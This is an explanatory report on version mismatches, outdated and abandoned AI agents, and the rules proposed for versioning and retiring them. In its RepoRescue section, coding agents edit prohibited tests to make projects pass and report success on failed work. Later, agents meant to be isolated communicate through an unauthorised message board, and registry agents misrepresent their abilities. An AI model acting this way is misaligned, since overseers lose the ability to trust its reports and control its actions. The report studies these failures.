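Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so the census cannot show how often a change disrupted an agent. Several experiments have measured the effects of replacing a model inside a working system.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of linked jobs in online shopping, travel planning and web research. About a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a sequence, they replaced the model but kept the surrounding software and the full record of earlier work. They compared the results with those of a run in which the new model did every job. The models included two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Google's Gemma, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

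Strong models generally did worse with a weaker model's record than with their own, and weak models did better with a stronger model's record. Earlier mistakes explain part of this, because a later purchase may depend on an earlier one. But the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier jobs.

The new model also adopted the old one's habits. When shopping with its own record, the larger Qwen model mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one did, but with the smaller model's record, it did both almost as rarely. Choi and colleagues measured such shifts on a scale where 0 means the new model behaves as usual and 1 means it behaves like the old one. For example, if the old model's searches average 4 words and the new model's normally average 10 but drop to 5 after the swap, the shift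 is (5 − 10)/(4 − 10), or 0.83.

They then tried removing the old model's reasoning from the record or replacing each earlier job with a summary. The table shows the average percentage of the remaining jobs that the new model completed.

| Replacement | Full record | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
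| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Stronger models did better with a summary than with the full record, probably because the summary kept the facts and removed most of the bad examples. Weaker models lost about half of their successes without the full record. Some services switch repeatedly between cheap and expensive models, so Choi and colleagues also tested a rule that summarises only the weaker model's work, and only when a stronger model takes over. This rule did better than passing on the full record in all 16 combinations they tried, by 0.6 to 18.6 percentage points.

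A mismatch between a single agent's new model and its old memory can therefore reduce the benefit of an upgrade. The upgrade may still be worthwhile, since a strong model with some bad habits can do better than the weak model it replaced. The models in these tests differed in size or maker and were not successive versions of one product. Choi and colleagues also needed to see the models' reasoning, which ruled out the main commercial models. They cite two other 2026 studies, of conversations and coding tasks, in which the direction of a switch also mattered.

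### Replacing one member of a team

Replacing one model in a team with a better one can also make the team worse. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve problems together by taking turns in a shared conversation. After 20 rounds of training, they replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer Qwen3 model that had 8 billion. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18 percent and recovered only gradually.

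The drop almost disappeared when they first trained the new model to respond much as the old one would have in 500 situations from the team's own work. That team also finished ahead of one that had skipped this step, by 27 percent on the mathematics problems and 24 percent on a set of detective puzzles.

The replacement model was more than five times as large as the original, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of generation alone. The old model had also trained with the team for 20 rounds, and the new one had not. Even a copy of the old model without that training might have lowered the score, but Xie and colleagues did not include this case among the three strategies they compared.

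Their main experiments concerned a different kind of mismatch. Developers can save money by recording a team's conversations once and then using the recordings to train each member in turn. But training the first member changes what it says, so the recordings are already out of date when the second member's turn comes. Let *d* be the largest error that one member's update can add. If the developers make new recordings after every update, the errors for *n* members add up to at most *nd*. If they keep using the first recordings, the last member's training is out of date by *n* − 1 updates, and the limit becomes

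d(1 + 2 + ... + n) = n(n + 1)d/2

For three members that is 6*d* instead of 3*d*, and for eight members it is 36*d* instead of 8*d*. These are worst cases, but the measured mismatch grew at nearly the predicted rates. With eight members, teams trained on old recordings solved 58.7 percent of the problems on a mathematics test, while teams trained with new recordings and a limit on the size of each update solved 87.9 percent. A company that tests its agent only against last year's recordings of other companies' agents would have a similar problem, which would grow as more of those agents changed.

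These teams exchanged text, which any language model can read. In some experimental systems, one model instead passes its internal numbers directly to another, which saves the time of writing and reading text. This requires a converter trained for that pair of models. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the sending model while keeping the converter, using two very small models from the Qwen and Llama families.

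The receiving Qwen model solved 12 percent of a set of mathematics problems with the original sender, 0.67 percent with the new sender, and 0.5 percent with no message. The old converter kept 1.5 to 10 percent of the benefit of communicating on these problems, depending on the receiving model. It kept none on a set of simulated household tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' solution, LatBridge, puts a fixed third model between the sending and receiving models, so replacing either one requires a new converter only on that side. In LatBridge's basic mode, the receiving models solved an average of 14.8 percent of the mathematics problems across eight combinations of small models. A faster mode scored higher, but it built the message from the task itself, so its results were the same whichever model was sending and are not evidence that the sender's information got through. The tests covered a single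 link, and each replacement model came from a different family than the one it replaced, so they provide little evidence about replacing one version of a model with the next.

Agents that understand one another may still fail to adjust to each other. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players divide the work. They paired agents with 12 automated partners that preferred different jobs and could switch between them during a game. In an open kitchen, an existing agent called ProAgent correctly identified its partner's current job 78 percent of the time. But in 41 percent of those correct cases, it chose or continued a job that didn't fit, such as one its partner was already doing.

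Goel and colleagues built an agent that interrupts its plan when its partner does something very unlikely for the job the agent thinks the partner is doing. It identified the partner's job about as often as ProAgent, but in one kitchen only 20 percent of its choices were poor. The improvement was smaller in the other two kitchens, where the rate of poor choices fell from 38 to 28 percent and from 47 to 42 percent. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, it replanned twice a game and scored about as well as agents that replanned 43 to 169 times.

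Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 did not consistently improve either agent. The partners in this game changed jobs rather than versions. Goel and colleagues had listed the possible jobs in advance, whereas a newly updated agent may do something nobody has anticipated.

None of these experiments varied the mix of versions across a large population of separately owned agents, and no published study appears to have done so by December 2026. The largest team described here had eight members, all controlled by one research group. Wang and Saxena simulated markets with hundreds of agents but did not test old versions against new ones.

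### Why few bug reports mention compatibility

Without such a study, developers' bug reports provide some indirect evidence. Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, all from before mid-November 2025. They picked out 944 that concerned several agents working together. Of these, 13 (1.4 percent) were mainly about compatibility.

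Problems with coordinating agents and running their tasks made up 22.0 percent, and problems with memory and shared information made up 14.7 percent. Many of these could occur among identical, up-to-date agents. For example, one developer reported that a sequence of agents stopped after the first had finished.

The 1.4 percent figure is a poor measure of version problems. All 13 cases involved data or messages in a form that another service did not accept, which can happen even when both services are up to date. Ur Rehman and colleagues also placed some clear version conflicts in other categories. For example, they used an update to the AutoGen toolkit that broke group conversations, which had worked three releases earlier, to illustrate both implementation and integration problems.

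The researchers could identify causes for only 57 percent of the reports. Of the 540 causes they found, 25 (4.6 percent) were dependency problems, which include missing files as well as mismatched versions.

Even a perfect count would be of little use for understanding agents with different owners, because a developer who uses one of these toolkits typically runs all the agents and chooses their versions. Developers also report crashes more readily than silent changes, which they may never notice. Still, ordinary coordination failures are so common in the study that there is some reason to doubt that version skew is the main cause of trouble between agents today.

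### Can language models adapt by themselves?

A language model can read a new tool description or an error message and try something else, whereas a router that receives an unfamiliar attribute can only follow its rules. If models do this well enough, old and new agents might work together far more easily than old and new routers do, and incompatibility between versions could become less of a problem as models improve.

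In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a related skill, repairing old programs that had stopped working because the software around them had changed. They collected 193 projects written in Python and 122 in Java. Each project passed its own tests in the software environment of its time but failed them in a modern one. The agents received each broken project without a description of the fault.

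Five agents tried the Python projects, four using the Claude Code harness with different models and one using GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's Codex harness. They got between 37 and 52 percent of the projects to pass, compared with 14.5 percent for a conventional tool that applies fixed rewriting rules, so the agents handled many changes that the tool's rules did not cover.

However, some agents got projects to pass by editing the tests, which their instructions prohibited. When Lin and colleagues removed those edits, the success rates of the four Claude Code agents fell to between 19.7 and 24.4 percent, while GPT-5.2's was 49.7 percent. Many of the agents could have made a proper repair. The success rate of the one using Kimi K2.5 rose from 22.8 to 41.5 percent when the software prevented it from editing tests.

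The hardest projects needed matching changes throughout the code. In a sample of 14, GPT-5.2 with Codex got all 14 to pass, and none of the Claude Code agents got more than two. The study can't show whether the model or the harness caused this difference.

Of 34 unmaintained Python projects that passed their tests again, only 22 worked in realistic use, and 12 of those also had a repair that addressed the original problem and showed no new faults in further checks. Lin and colleagues estimate that agents reported success in 32 to 76 percent of failed sessions, depending on the agent. Another agent that relied on such a report could build on work that was still broken.

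These results partly support the objection, and they probably understate what current agents can do, because much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.2. But the agents in the study had advantages that agents in ordinary use may lack. They knew that something was wrong, could run the tests any number of times, and could read the code of the software that had changed. A change may produce no error. When an old copy of GitHub's server makes a repository public, for example, the agent's request still succeeds. A capable agent could check the privacy setting afterwards, but it may have no reason to do so.

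Adaptation can also fail when both agents adapt at once. Suppose a seller's agent quotes prices without tax, and a buyer's agent assumes that prices include tax. Both notice the problem, and each switches to the other's convention, so they still disagree. If each agent switches with probability *p* in every round until they agree, the chance that exactly one switches in a round is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is zero if both always switch and highest, at one half, when *p* is one half. The agents then have about a 94 percent chance of agreeing within four rounds. They might agree sooner by discussing the problem. A rule that the agent running the newer version always switches would fix the disagreement in one round, but each agent would have to know which version the other was running.

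## Outdated and abandoned AI agents found running in 2026

Most agents don't show which version they are running, but outsiders can sometimes work it out. In February 2026 a security firm searched the internet for copies of OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines, and found tens of thousands, most of them apparently out of date. In October another firm reported that most of the agents enabled by its customers had not run for two months. Neither figure is a count of abandoned agents.

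### OpenClaw in February 2026

OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to its owner's files, accounts and messaging apps, so the owner can give it jobs through apps such as WhatsApp. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, then OpenClaw two days later.

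SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, searched for OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. It found 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Reports of the scan added that 78 percent were older versions. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a set of third-party notes, shows that this figure combines the 39.5 percent of panels still named Clawdbot and the 38.5 percent still named Moltbot, so it counts panels by brand name rather than version number.

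Owners had little time to update, as the dates show. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the date of the fix, and the next two dates come from University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger releases Clawdbot |
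| 27 January 2026 | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot |
| 29 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw, and version 2026.1.29 fixes three serious flaws |
| 3 February | Researchers publish one of the flaws |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard publishes its scan |

Owners with an old copy had gone at most 11 days without installing the fix, and no copy could have been more than 11 weeks old. The scan measured a short delay in updating and could not have detected abandonment.

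The 78 percent may also overstate the delay. The project used the name Moltbot for only two days, before the biggest surge in its popularity, yet more than a third of the panels carried it. The panel may have kept the old title for a while after the rename, in which case some "Moltbot" copies already had the fix. However, some panels titled OpenClaw may have been running outdated builds.

Other figures from the scan are hard to reconcile. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as open to takeover, which is 32 percent of the copies or 45 percent of the addresses. The press reported that 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. The total had also risen from 24,034 during the research, partly because the firm began recognising panels by their icons as well as their titles.

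Exposed copies are probably not typical either. According to the third-party notes, an ordinary installation accepted connections only from the owner's computer. A packaged version for servers was more open. People who leave a control panel open to the internet may also be slower to install updates.

### Why a falling share of old versions can mislead

SecurityScorecard's live count of exposed OpenClaw instances soon passed 135,000, according to the news report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Jeremy Turner, who leads the firm's threat research, said such counts usually fall after the first scan as owners install fixes. This count rose because people were adopting OpenClaw faster than they were securing it.

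Growth like this changes the share of old versions even if nobody updates. If 78 percent of the first 40,214 copies were old, every later copy ran a new version, and no owner installed an update, the old share would have fallen to 23 percent by the time the total reached 135,000. Measuring updates requires following the same copies over time, and no published scan appears to have done this for OpenClaw since February.

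Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines, and some self-hosted agents use these models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded the Ollama version at each address that answered. They found 152,137 addresses in total.

For each of five security fixes, researchers listed the addresses running an older version on a starting date, then checked them again on the last day. Only 0.43 to 2.90 percent had upgraded, 30 to 65 percent had disappeared, and the rest, roughly a third to two thirds, were still running an old version. Yet for one of these fixes, the share of all copies that lacked it fell from 55 to 24 percent in seven months, because old copies went offline and newer ones replaced them. The drop made it look as if many owners were upgrading when few were.

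The low upgrade rate needs some correction because it includes addresses that had disappeared. Without them, the rate could be as high as 8 percent. Addresses also don't match machines exactly, as the Mirai researchers found with cameras. If an owner updated Ollama and then received a new address, the scan would count one old copy leaving and one new copy arriving. Some copies may have disappeared from the scan because their owners closed off access, which is a good response to a security flaw.

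Xu and colleagues also found that some copies were already out of date when first observed. Depending on the fix, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date with a version that lacked that fix. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. An outdated program may therefore have an active owner who recently installed an old package.

### How quickly OpenClaw's flaws and skills accumulated

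A copy of OpenClaw quickly became outdated if its owner didn't update it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. At that rate, an owner who didn't update for 30 days would have missed about 190 advisories, though many concerned features that the owner might not use. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found 629 by 23 September, but it counted only advisories that GitHub staff had reviewed, so the small increase doesn't show that the pace had slowed.

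The number of advisories also depends on how many people look for flaws, and OpenClaw's sudden fame led many people to look. A program with few advisories may simply have had less scrutiny.

The OpenClaw project itself was still maintained in 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers made 16,832 changes to its main code in May and 7,124 in June. The June figure was less than half of May's but more than three times that of December 2025. New releases were still coming out in October (OpenClaw, *v2026.10.1*, 2026). Updating could take some effort, however. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advised owners to make a backup before installing the August release, which changed how the program stores conversations.

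Neglect is more likely among the skills, or written procedures, that OpenClaw's users share. Xiong and Zhang studied ClawHub, the public registry for these skills, and found that listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days. New listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. Only 41 percent of the listings in June had more than one version.

A single version is weak evidence that a skill has been abandoned, since most of these skills were only a few months old and a short procedure may need no changes. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which studied skills for software engineering, found that most had stopped changing after their first release. It also found that some with long release histories had published the same content repeatedly, so having many versions is weak evidence of maintenance. The registry removes few skills, and 97.5 percent of the listings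 from June were still there in July. Xiong and Zhang warn that a visible listing may have no one maintaining it.

Skills can go out of date even if their text stays correct. *Beyond Gain* (2026) notes that a skill's value depends on the model that uses it. For example, a skill may tell a weak model to split every calculation into ten steps, but a stronger model that follows the same instruction wastes time or makes new mistakes. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found developers who had copied a skill into their own project and not kept the copy in sync with the original. Even if the publisher corrected an error promptly, the correction would not reach those projects.

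### Tool servers that nobody maintains

Researchers have tried several ways to count unmaintained MCP servers, through which agents reach outside tools. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) looked at when developers last changed each server's code:

- 40.9 percent had changed within 90 days;
- 37.2 percent had changed within a year, but not in the past three months;
- 21.9 percent had not changed for more than a year.

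The study describes the servers idle for more than a year as abandoned. But MCP was less than a year old when the study first appeared, so those projects would predate the protocol. Some of them may never have been working MCP servers.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,774 server projects and kept the 473 that passed its tests for active development. The tests excluded projects with fewer than five contributors, fewer than 100 changes or no open problem reports. A small server that one person had finished, and that worked perfectly, would have failed all of them, so the 73 percent of projects that were excluded may not all have been abandoned.

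Popular servers may get plenty of attention from their developers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites research on 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which found that their developers were more active than those of traditional open-source projects.

Connection tests come closer to what an agent would experience. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in 12 weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier test. The three-day loss was larger than the 12-week loss, probably because the second study included many temporary servers on shared hosting. A single scan can therefore give a misleading count.

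A server that disappears causes an error that someone can notice, but one that keeps running with an unrepaired flaw may not. Maintained servers also cause mismatches because their developers keep changing them. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that 54.6 percent of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. An agent that nobody maintains can therefore stop working properly when developers update its tools.

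### Agents that companies enabled and stopped using

The October figures come from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that about 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 percent had not run in 180. The figures do not measure how many of these dormant agents had lost their owners.

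Some of these agents were probably between scheduled jobs. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days. On a random day, the chance that it last ran more than 60 days ago is (91 − 60)/91, or 34 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other schedules.

| Schedule | Chance of looking dormant at 60 days | Chance of looking dormant at 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0% | 0% |
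| Quarterly | 34% | 0% |
| Twice a year | 67% | 1% |
| Yearly | 84% | 51% |

Quarterly jobs inflate the 60-day figure, but not by much. If one agent in five ran quarterly, those agents would add about 7 percentage points to the 60-day figure and nothing to the 180-day figure. Yearly jobs alone could explain the 180-day figure of 44 percent only if they made up 87 percent of all agents, which is implausible. Agents that wait for rare events, such as a product recall, may account for some of the rest.

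Short experiments are a more likely explanation. Suppose a company builds ten agents every month, uses each one for a month and deletes none. After a year it has 120 agents, of which 90 (75 percent) have been idle for more than 60 days and 50 (42 percent) for more than 180 days. Both percentages are very close to those Arrakis found. Other patterns would fit these two numbers equally well, but the example shows that companies could get such results without having forgotten many important agents.

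Arrakis sells security products for agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise neglect, and its customers may differ from other companies. SecurityScorecard has a similar reason to emphasise exposed systems. Their counts may still be accurate, but neither firm used a random sample, and no official body appears to have published a comparable count.

Arrakis's evidence on access is more worrying than its evidence on idleness. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. A webhook is a web address that starts an agent when another program sends it a message, and a signature lets the agent check who sent the message. If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, these made up about 19 percent of all enabled agents. About 19 percent of agents also had non-expiring keys in their settings.

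New agents can have the same weaknesses. Arrakis found an unsecured trigger in 22.9 percent of all the agents it examined, including active ones, so most of these triggers probably came from careless setup rather than neglect. Dormancy matters because nobody expects a dormant agent to run, so a run may go unnoticed.

### How an agent outlives its purpose

An agent can end up abandoned with working access even if no single mistake caused it. For example, an engineer at a furniture shop might build an agent to compensate customers for late deliveries.

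1. In March the engineer gives the agent a key to the payment system and tells it to refund $50 for any delivery more than a week late.
2. In July the engineer leaves. The shop closes her personal account, but the key belongs to a shared account and still works.
3. In September the shop decides to give vouchers instead of refunds. Staff update the agents on their list, which does not include this one.
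4. In November a courier's agent reports a late delivery to the address it has always used. The old agent starts and pays the refund.

Every message in this example is valid, and both agents follow their instructions. The same agent with the new instructions would have sent a voucher, so neglect caused the error. If the key had belonged to the engineer's own account, the agent would have stopped in July. *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running* (Dodds, 2026) describes both outcomes but gives no data on how often either happens. The essay appears on the blog of a company that sells tools for managing agents' keys.

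An agent that still has an owner can also keep access it should have lost. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an invented training exercise, the company's policy is to replace keys every 90 days. Such a policy protects only the keys that someone has recorded, and nobody added the key from the agent's prototype to the list.

The courier's agent matters in the furniture example because it keeps the old agent in use. Pogorelec reports that some of the agents Arrakis examined could pass a task to another agent, which did the work with its own access. The first agent could therefore receive results it didn't have permission to get directly. An active agent can thus depend on a forgotten one, and the active agent's owner may not know that nobody maintains the other. Switching off the forgotten agent could break something useful, as Wikipedia's editors discovered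 when ClueBot NG stopped.

Even removing an agent's access may not stop it at once. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws. One lesson listed in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) is that long-running tasks must recheck their permissions, so that withdrawing a permission also stops work already under way. Failure to recheck is the same weakness that let Amazon's slow Enactor apply an old plan, and it can occur in a fully updated agent.

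### Few recorded failures between agents

As of December 2026, no public incident report appears to describe an abandoned agent causing a failure by following old instructions when it interacted with another owner's agent. There is much stronger evidence that forgotten agents keep their access than that they have disrupted other agents.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw copies to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that the agents caused the breaches or were abandoned by their owners. Only one of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified concerned communication between agents. They say the number is low because such communication is new, and they warn against treating the low number as a sign of safety. Advisories also record software flaws rather than accidents, so an outdated refund rule would not appear in them.

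The largest documented case of agents interacting in an unintended way involved agents in active use, so retiring old ones would not have prevented it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated tests at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. Pogorelec reports that the agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

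The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that they are rare. In the furniture example, the courier's agent would receive an ordinary reply, and the shop's accounts would show an ordinary refund. To catch the mistake, someone would have to remember the new policy, notice the payment and trace it to an agent missing from the shop's list. Nobody has the job of doing this for an abandoned agent, and the company dealing with one usually can't tell that it is abandoned.

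## Rules for declaring, supporting and retiring agent versions

A company could recognise an outdated or abandoned agent if every agent had a reliable record of its versions, its owner and the date its permissions end. Researchers, software companies and standards groups have proposed rules for creating such records and acting on them. An organisation that owns all the agents involved can adopt most of these rules easily, but applying them to someone else's agent is much harder.

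### Declaring versions

A useful declaration would cover an agent's model, tools and instructions. The owner could list the dated name of the model and the version of every tool. Instructions are often confidential, but the owner could publish a hash of them, so that others could tell when they had changed without seeing them. *Recursive Governance* proposes a similar check inside a company. Each time an agent runs, software compares the hash of its current instructions with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ.

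Software can produce such a declaration automatically, so making one takes little effort. False alarms are a bigger problem, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as rewriting a refund policy does.

Current protocols provide less information than this. An MCP server should state its software's name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this information and that agents should not change their behaviour because of it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does not list a version among the parts of a tool definition. The MCP registry requires a version for each server, according to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), but that single version covers all the server's tools.

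The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to pass work to one another, uses a published description called an Agent Card. Its fields include the agent's own version, according to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*. But A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal workings, so an owner can change an agent's model or instructions without telling anyone.

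Declarations can also be false. An owner can sign an Agent Card, which lets others check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since, but the signature doesn't make the contents accurate. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a public registry of agents, reports from its own tests that agents could misrepresent their abilities to be chosen. Honest mistakes may be more common, since an owner can easily change an agent and forget to update its card.

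### Agreeing on a protocol version, or refusing

MCP names each version after the date of its last incompatible change. Until July 2026, an agent's software and a server settled on a version in an opening exchange. The version of 28 July 2026 replaced this with a check on every request, which Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out:

1. The agent's software sends a request that names a protocol version.
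2. If the server supports that version, it answers the request.
3. If not, it returns an error that lists the versions it supports.
4. The agent's software tries again with a version that both support, or tells the user that there isn't one.

Programs that know only the older versions still expect the opening exchange, so they cannot work with programs that know only the new one.

| Agent's software | Old-only server | Server with both | New-only server |
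|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | Works | Works | Fails |
| Both | Works | Works | Works |
| New only | Fails | Works | Works |

An old agent that contacts a new server gets an error. When a new agent contacts an old server, it may get an error or no reply, or the server may process the request under the old rules. The last outcome is the most dangerous because the agent may get no sign that anything went wrong.

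A2A also puts a version on every request. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a request without one counts as version 0.3, so a developer who forgets it gets the old rules. An agent that supports only version 1.0 refuses requests made under 0.3, but its owner can offer a second address for the old version. According to Microsoft (2026), version 1.0 was the first stable release of A2A.

Strict refusal prevents misunderstandings but can cut off useful programs. The database company pgEdge had an MCP server that answered with a 2024 version of the protocol, whatever version the client requested. OpenAI's coding agent Codex refused to connect because that version was older than the connection method in use. PgEdge then changed the server to answer with the newest suitable version. The refusal exposed a real fault, as Thomson and Schinazi would have hoped, but an abandoned server would have stayed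 cut off because nobody would have fixed it.

Maintained programs can prevent these losses by supporting both versions. Suppose 15 percent of agents and 15 percent of servers support only the old version and will never be updated. If all the others support only the new version, 25.5 percent of random agent-server pairs fail. If 50 percent of agents and servers support both versions and the remaining 35 percent support only the new one, 10.5 percent of pairs fail. If all maintained programs support both, none fail. However, their owners then have to maintain and test code for both versions, and any security weakness in the old version stays in use.

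### What negotiation cannot express

Two programs that agree on a protocol version can exchange messages, but the version doesn't show how either will behave. For example, the two releases of GitHub's server with different privacy defaults could both pass a version check. In A2A, a seller's agent could keep the same protocol version after its owner halves the refund period.

MCP servers can send a notice when their list of tools changes, but it goes only to subscribed software and doesn't describe the change. Agent software may save the list for as long as the server suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) made it compulsory for servers to suggest a lifetime, and the protocol's documentation gives five minutes as an example. With that lifetime, an agent that isn't subscribed could use an outdated tool definition for five minutes without breaking any rule.

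*RFC 001* (2026), a proposal from the software vendor MCProspero, matches the model's response to the seriousness of a server change. The model adopts harmless changes silently. If a server adds features but old requests still work, the model mentions the new features at a natural pause. If old requests no longer work, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. The proposal also covers agents whose original instructions have become outdated.

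The weakness is that developers must classify each change correctly. When GitHub's server changed its default privacy setting, old requests still worked, so a developer could have put the change in the milder category. Stating important settings in every request is more reliable, as Kim and Kang found, but an agent's owner has to know which settings matter.

### Limits on the gap between versions

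Some systems allow different versions to run together but limit how far apart they can be. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, publishes such a limit. In each group of machines, a central server sends instructions, and a small program on each machine, called a kubelet, carries them out. A kubelet may be up to three minor versions older than the central server but never newer. Until 2023 the limit was two.

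Suppose the central server runs version 1.33 and the kubelets (the agents on each machine) run versions 1.30 to 1.33. Before updating the server to 1.34, the operator must update any kubelet on 1.30 to at least 1.31. The other kubelets can wait until after the server update. Updating the server first ensures that a kubelet never relies on a feature the server doesn't have yet.

The limit also reduces testing, because only 24 of the 45 possible pairs among ten versions are within three versions of each other. But operators have to keep updating even when everything works. Kubernetes releases about three minor versions a year, so a new kubelet can stay in place for more than a year. If the supplier of an AI agent released a version every month, the same limit would force an update about every four months.

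The policy works partly because one operator controls the whole group and can update its parts in the right order. Agents from two companies have no such order, because neither is the central server. The numbers are also useful only if developers keep neighbouring versions compatible. GitHub's versions 1.3 and 1.4 were adjacent, so any limit that allowed a difference of one version would have permitted that mixture.

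The Model Context Protocol's published rules require a feature marked for removal to stay for at least 12 months, or 90 days in urgent cases. This gives owners time to plan, but the rule took effect in the same release that dropped the opening exchange, so it did not protect programs that relied on that exchange. In announcing the release, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged "some migration cost" for developers. The rule also covers only the protocol, so the owner of a server can still change or withdraw a tool without notice.

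### Retesting when the model changes

Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports that people who run company systems are increasingly concerned about model changes. *Recursive Governance* sets out a strict procedure for retesting. Software regularly checks with the model's provider which version is current. If the version has changed, the software suspends every affected agent and discards the records of its normal behaviour. The agent can resume only after passing a full set of tests, and its owner can get an exemption only if the agent is in the lowest of three risk groups.

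The procedure could require a lot of testing and staff time. It requires at least 500 sample runs for each high-risk agent, 200 for each medium-risk agent and 50 for each low-risk agent, and people must review at least a tenth of them. The paper's example company has four high-risk, six medium-risk and seven low-risk agents. If all 17 used the same model, a new release of that model would suspend them all until the company had completed at least 3,550 runs and staff had reviewed at least 355 of them. At five minutes each, the reviews alone would take about 30 hours.

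The paper did not test this procedure. Its simulation used artificial data and no language model. When one agent was made to fail a test, the system blocked the six agents that depended on that agent and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation shows that the program worked as designed but doesn't show whether the tests would catch a harmful model change. The procedure also fails if a provider changes a model but keeps its version name.

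An owner who has pinned the old version can avoid the interruption by testing the new one before the old one is retired. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes suitable stages. The new version first goes through compatibility checks and isolated tests. It then runs beside the old version on live inputs without controlling anything, and takes over only if the results are good. If problems appear later, the owner restores the old version. Running both versions costs more, and the trial can miss failures between agents. Other companies' agents never receive the new version's messages during the trial, so any feedback loop with them would appear only after the switch.

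*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) tried a simpler system on six working agents. Each agent answered five prompts, and those that passed could move towards public release. Agents based on Amazon's Nova Pro model won initial approval but were held back from release because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the required 0.70. This is evidence that the choice of test matters, especially for agents that negotiate over several messages.

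A test of only five prompts has a 59 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one request in ten. An owner would need 29 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of catching it, and 299 for a fault that affects one request in a hundred. The system also had a rule to retest any agent whose last test was more than seven days old, but the trial never triggered it. The researchers only simulated the removal of a failing agent.

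### Owners and permissions that expire

Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable person or organisation who answers for its actions, the work it does and the limits on it. To do this, an organisation can record an owner and a deputy for each agent, and transfer a departing employee's agents to someone else before closing the employee's account. This takes little effort, but the record can go out of date, and a named owner may not understand the agent or read its warnings, just as Knight Capital employees left 97 emails unread.

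Making permissions expire would catch some of these cases. Each permission would end after a fixed period unless someone confirmed that the agent still needed it, so an abandoned agent would lose its access even if everyone had forgotten it. If an agent creates other agents, their permissions should end no later than its own.

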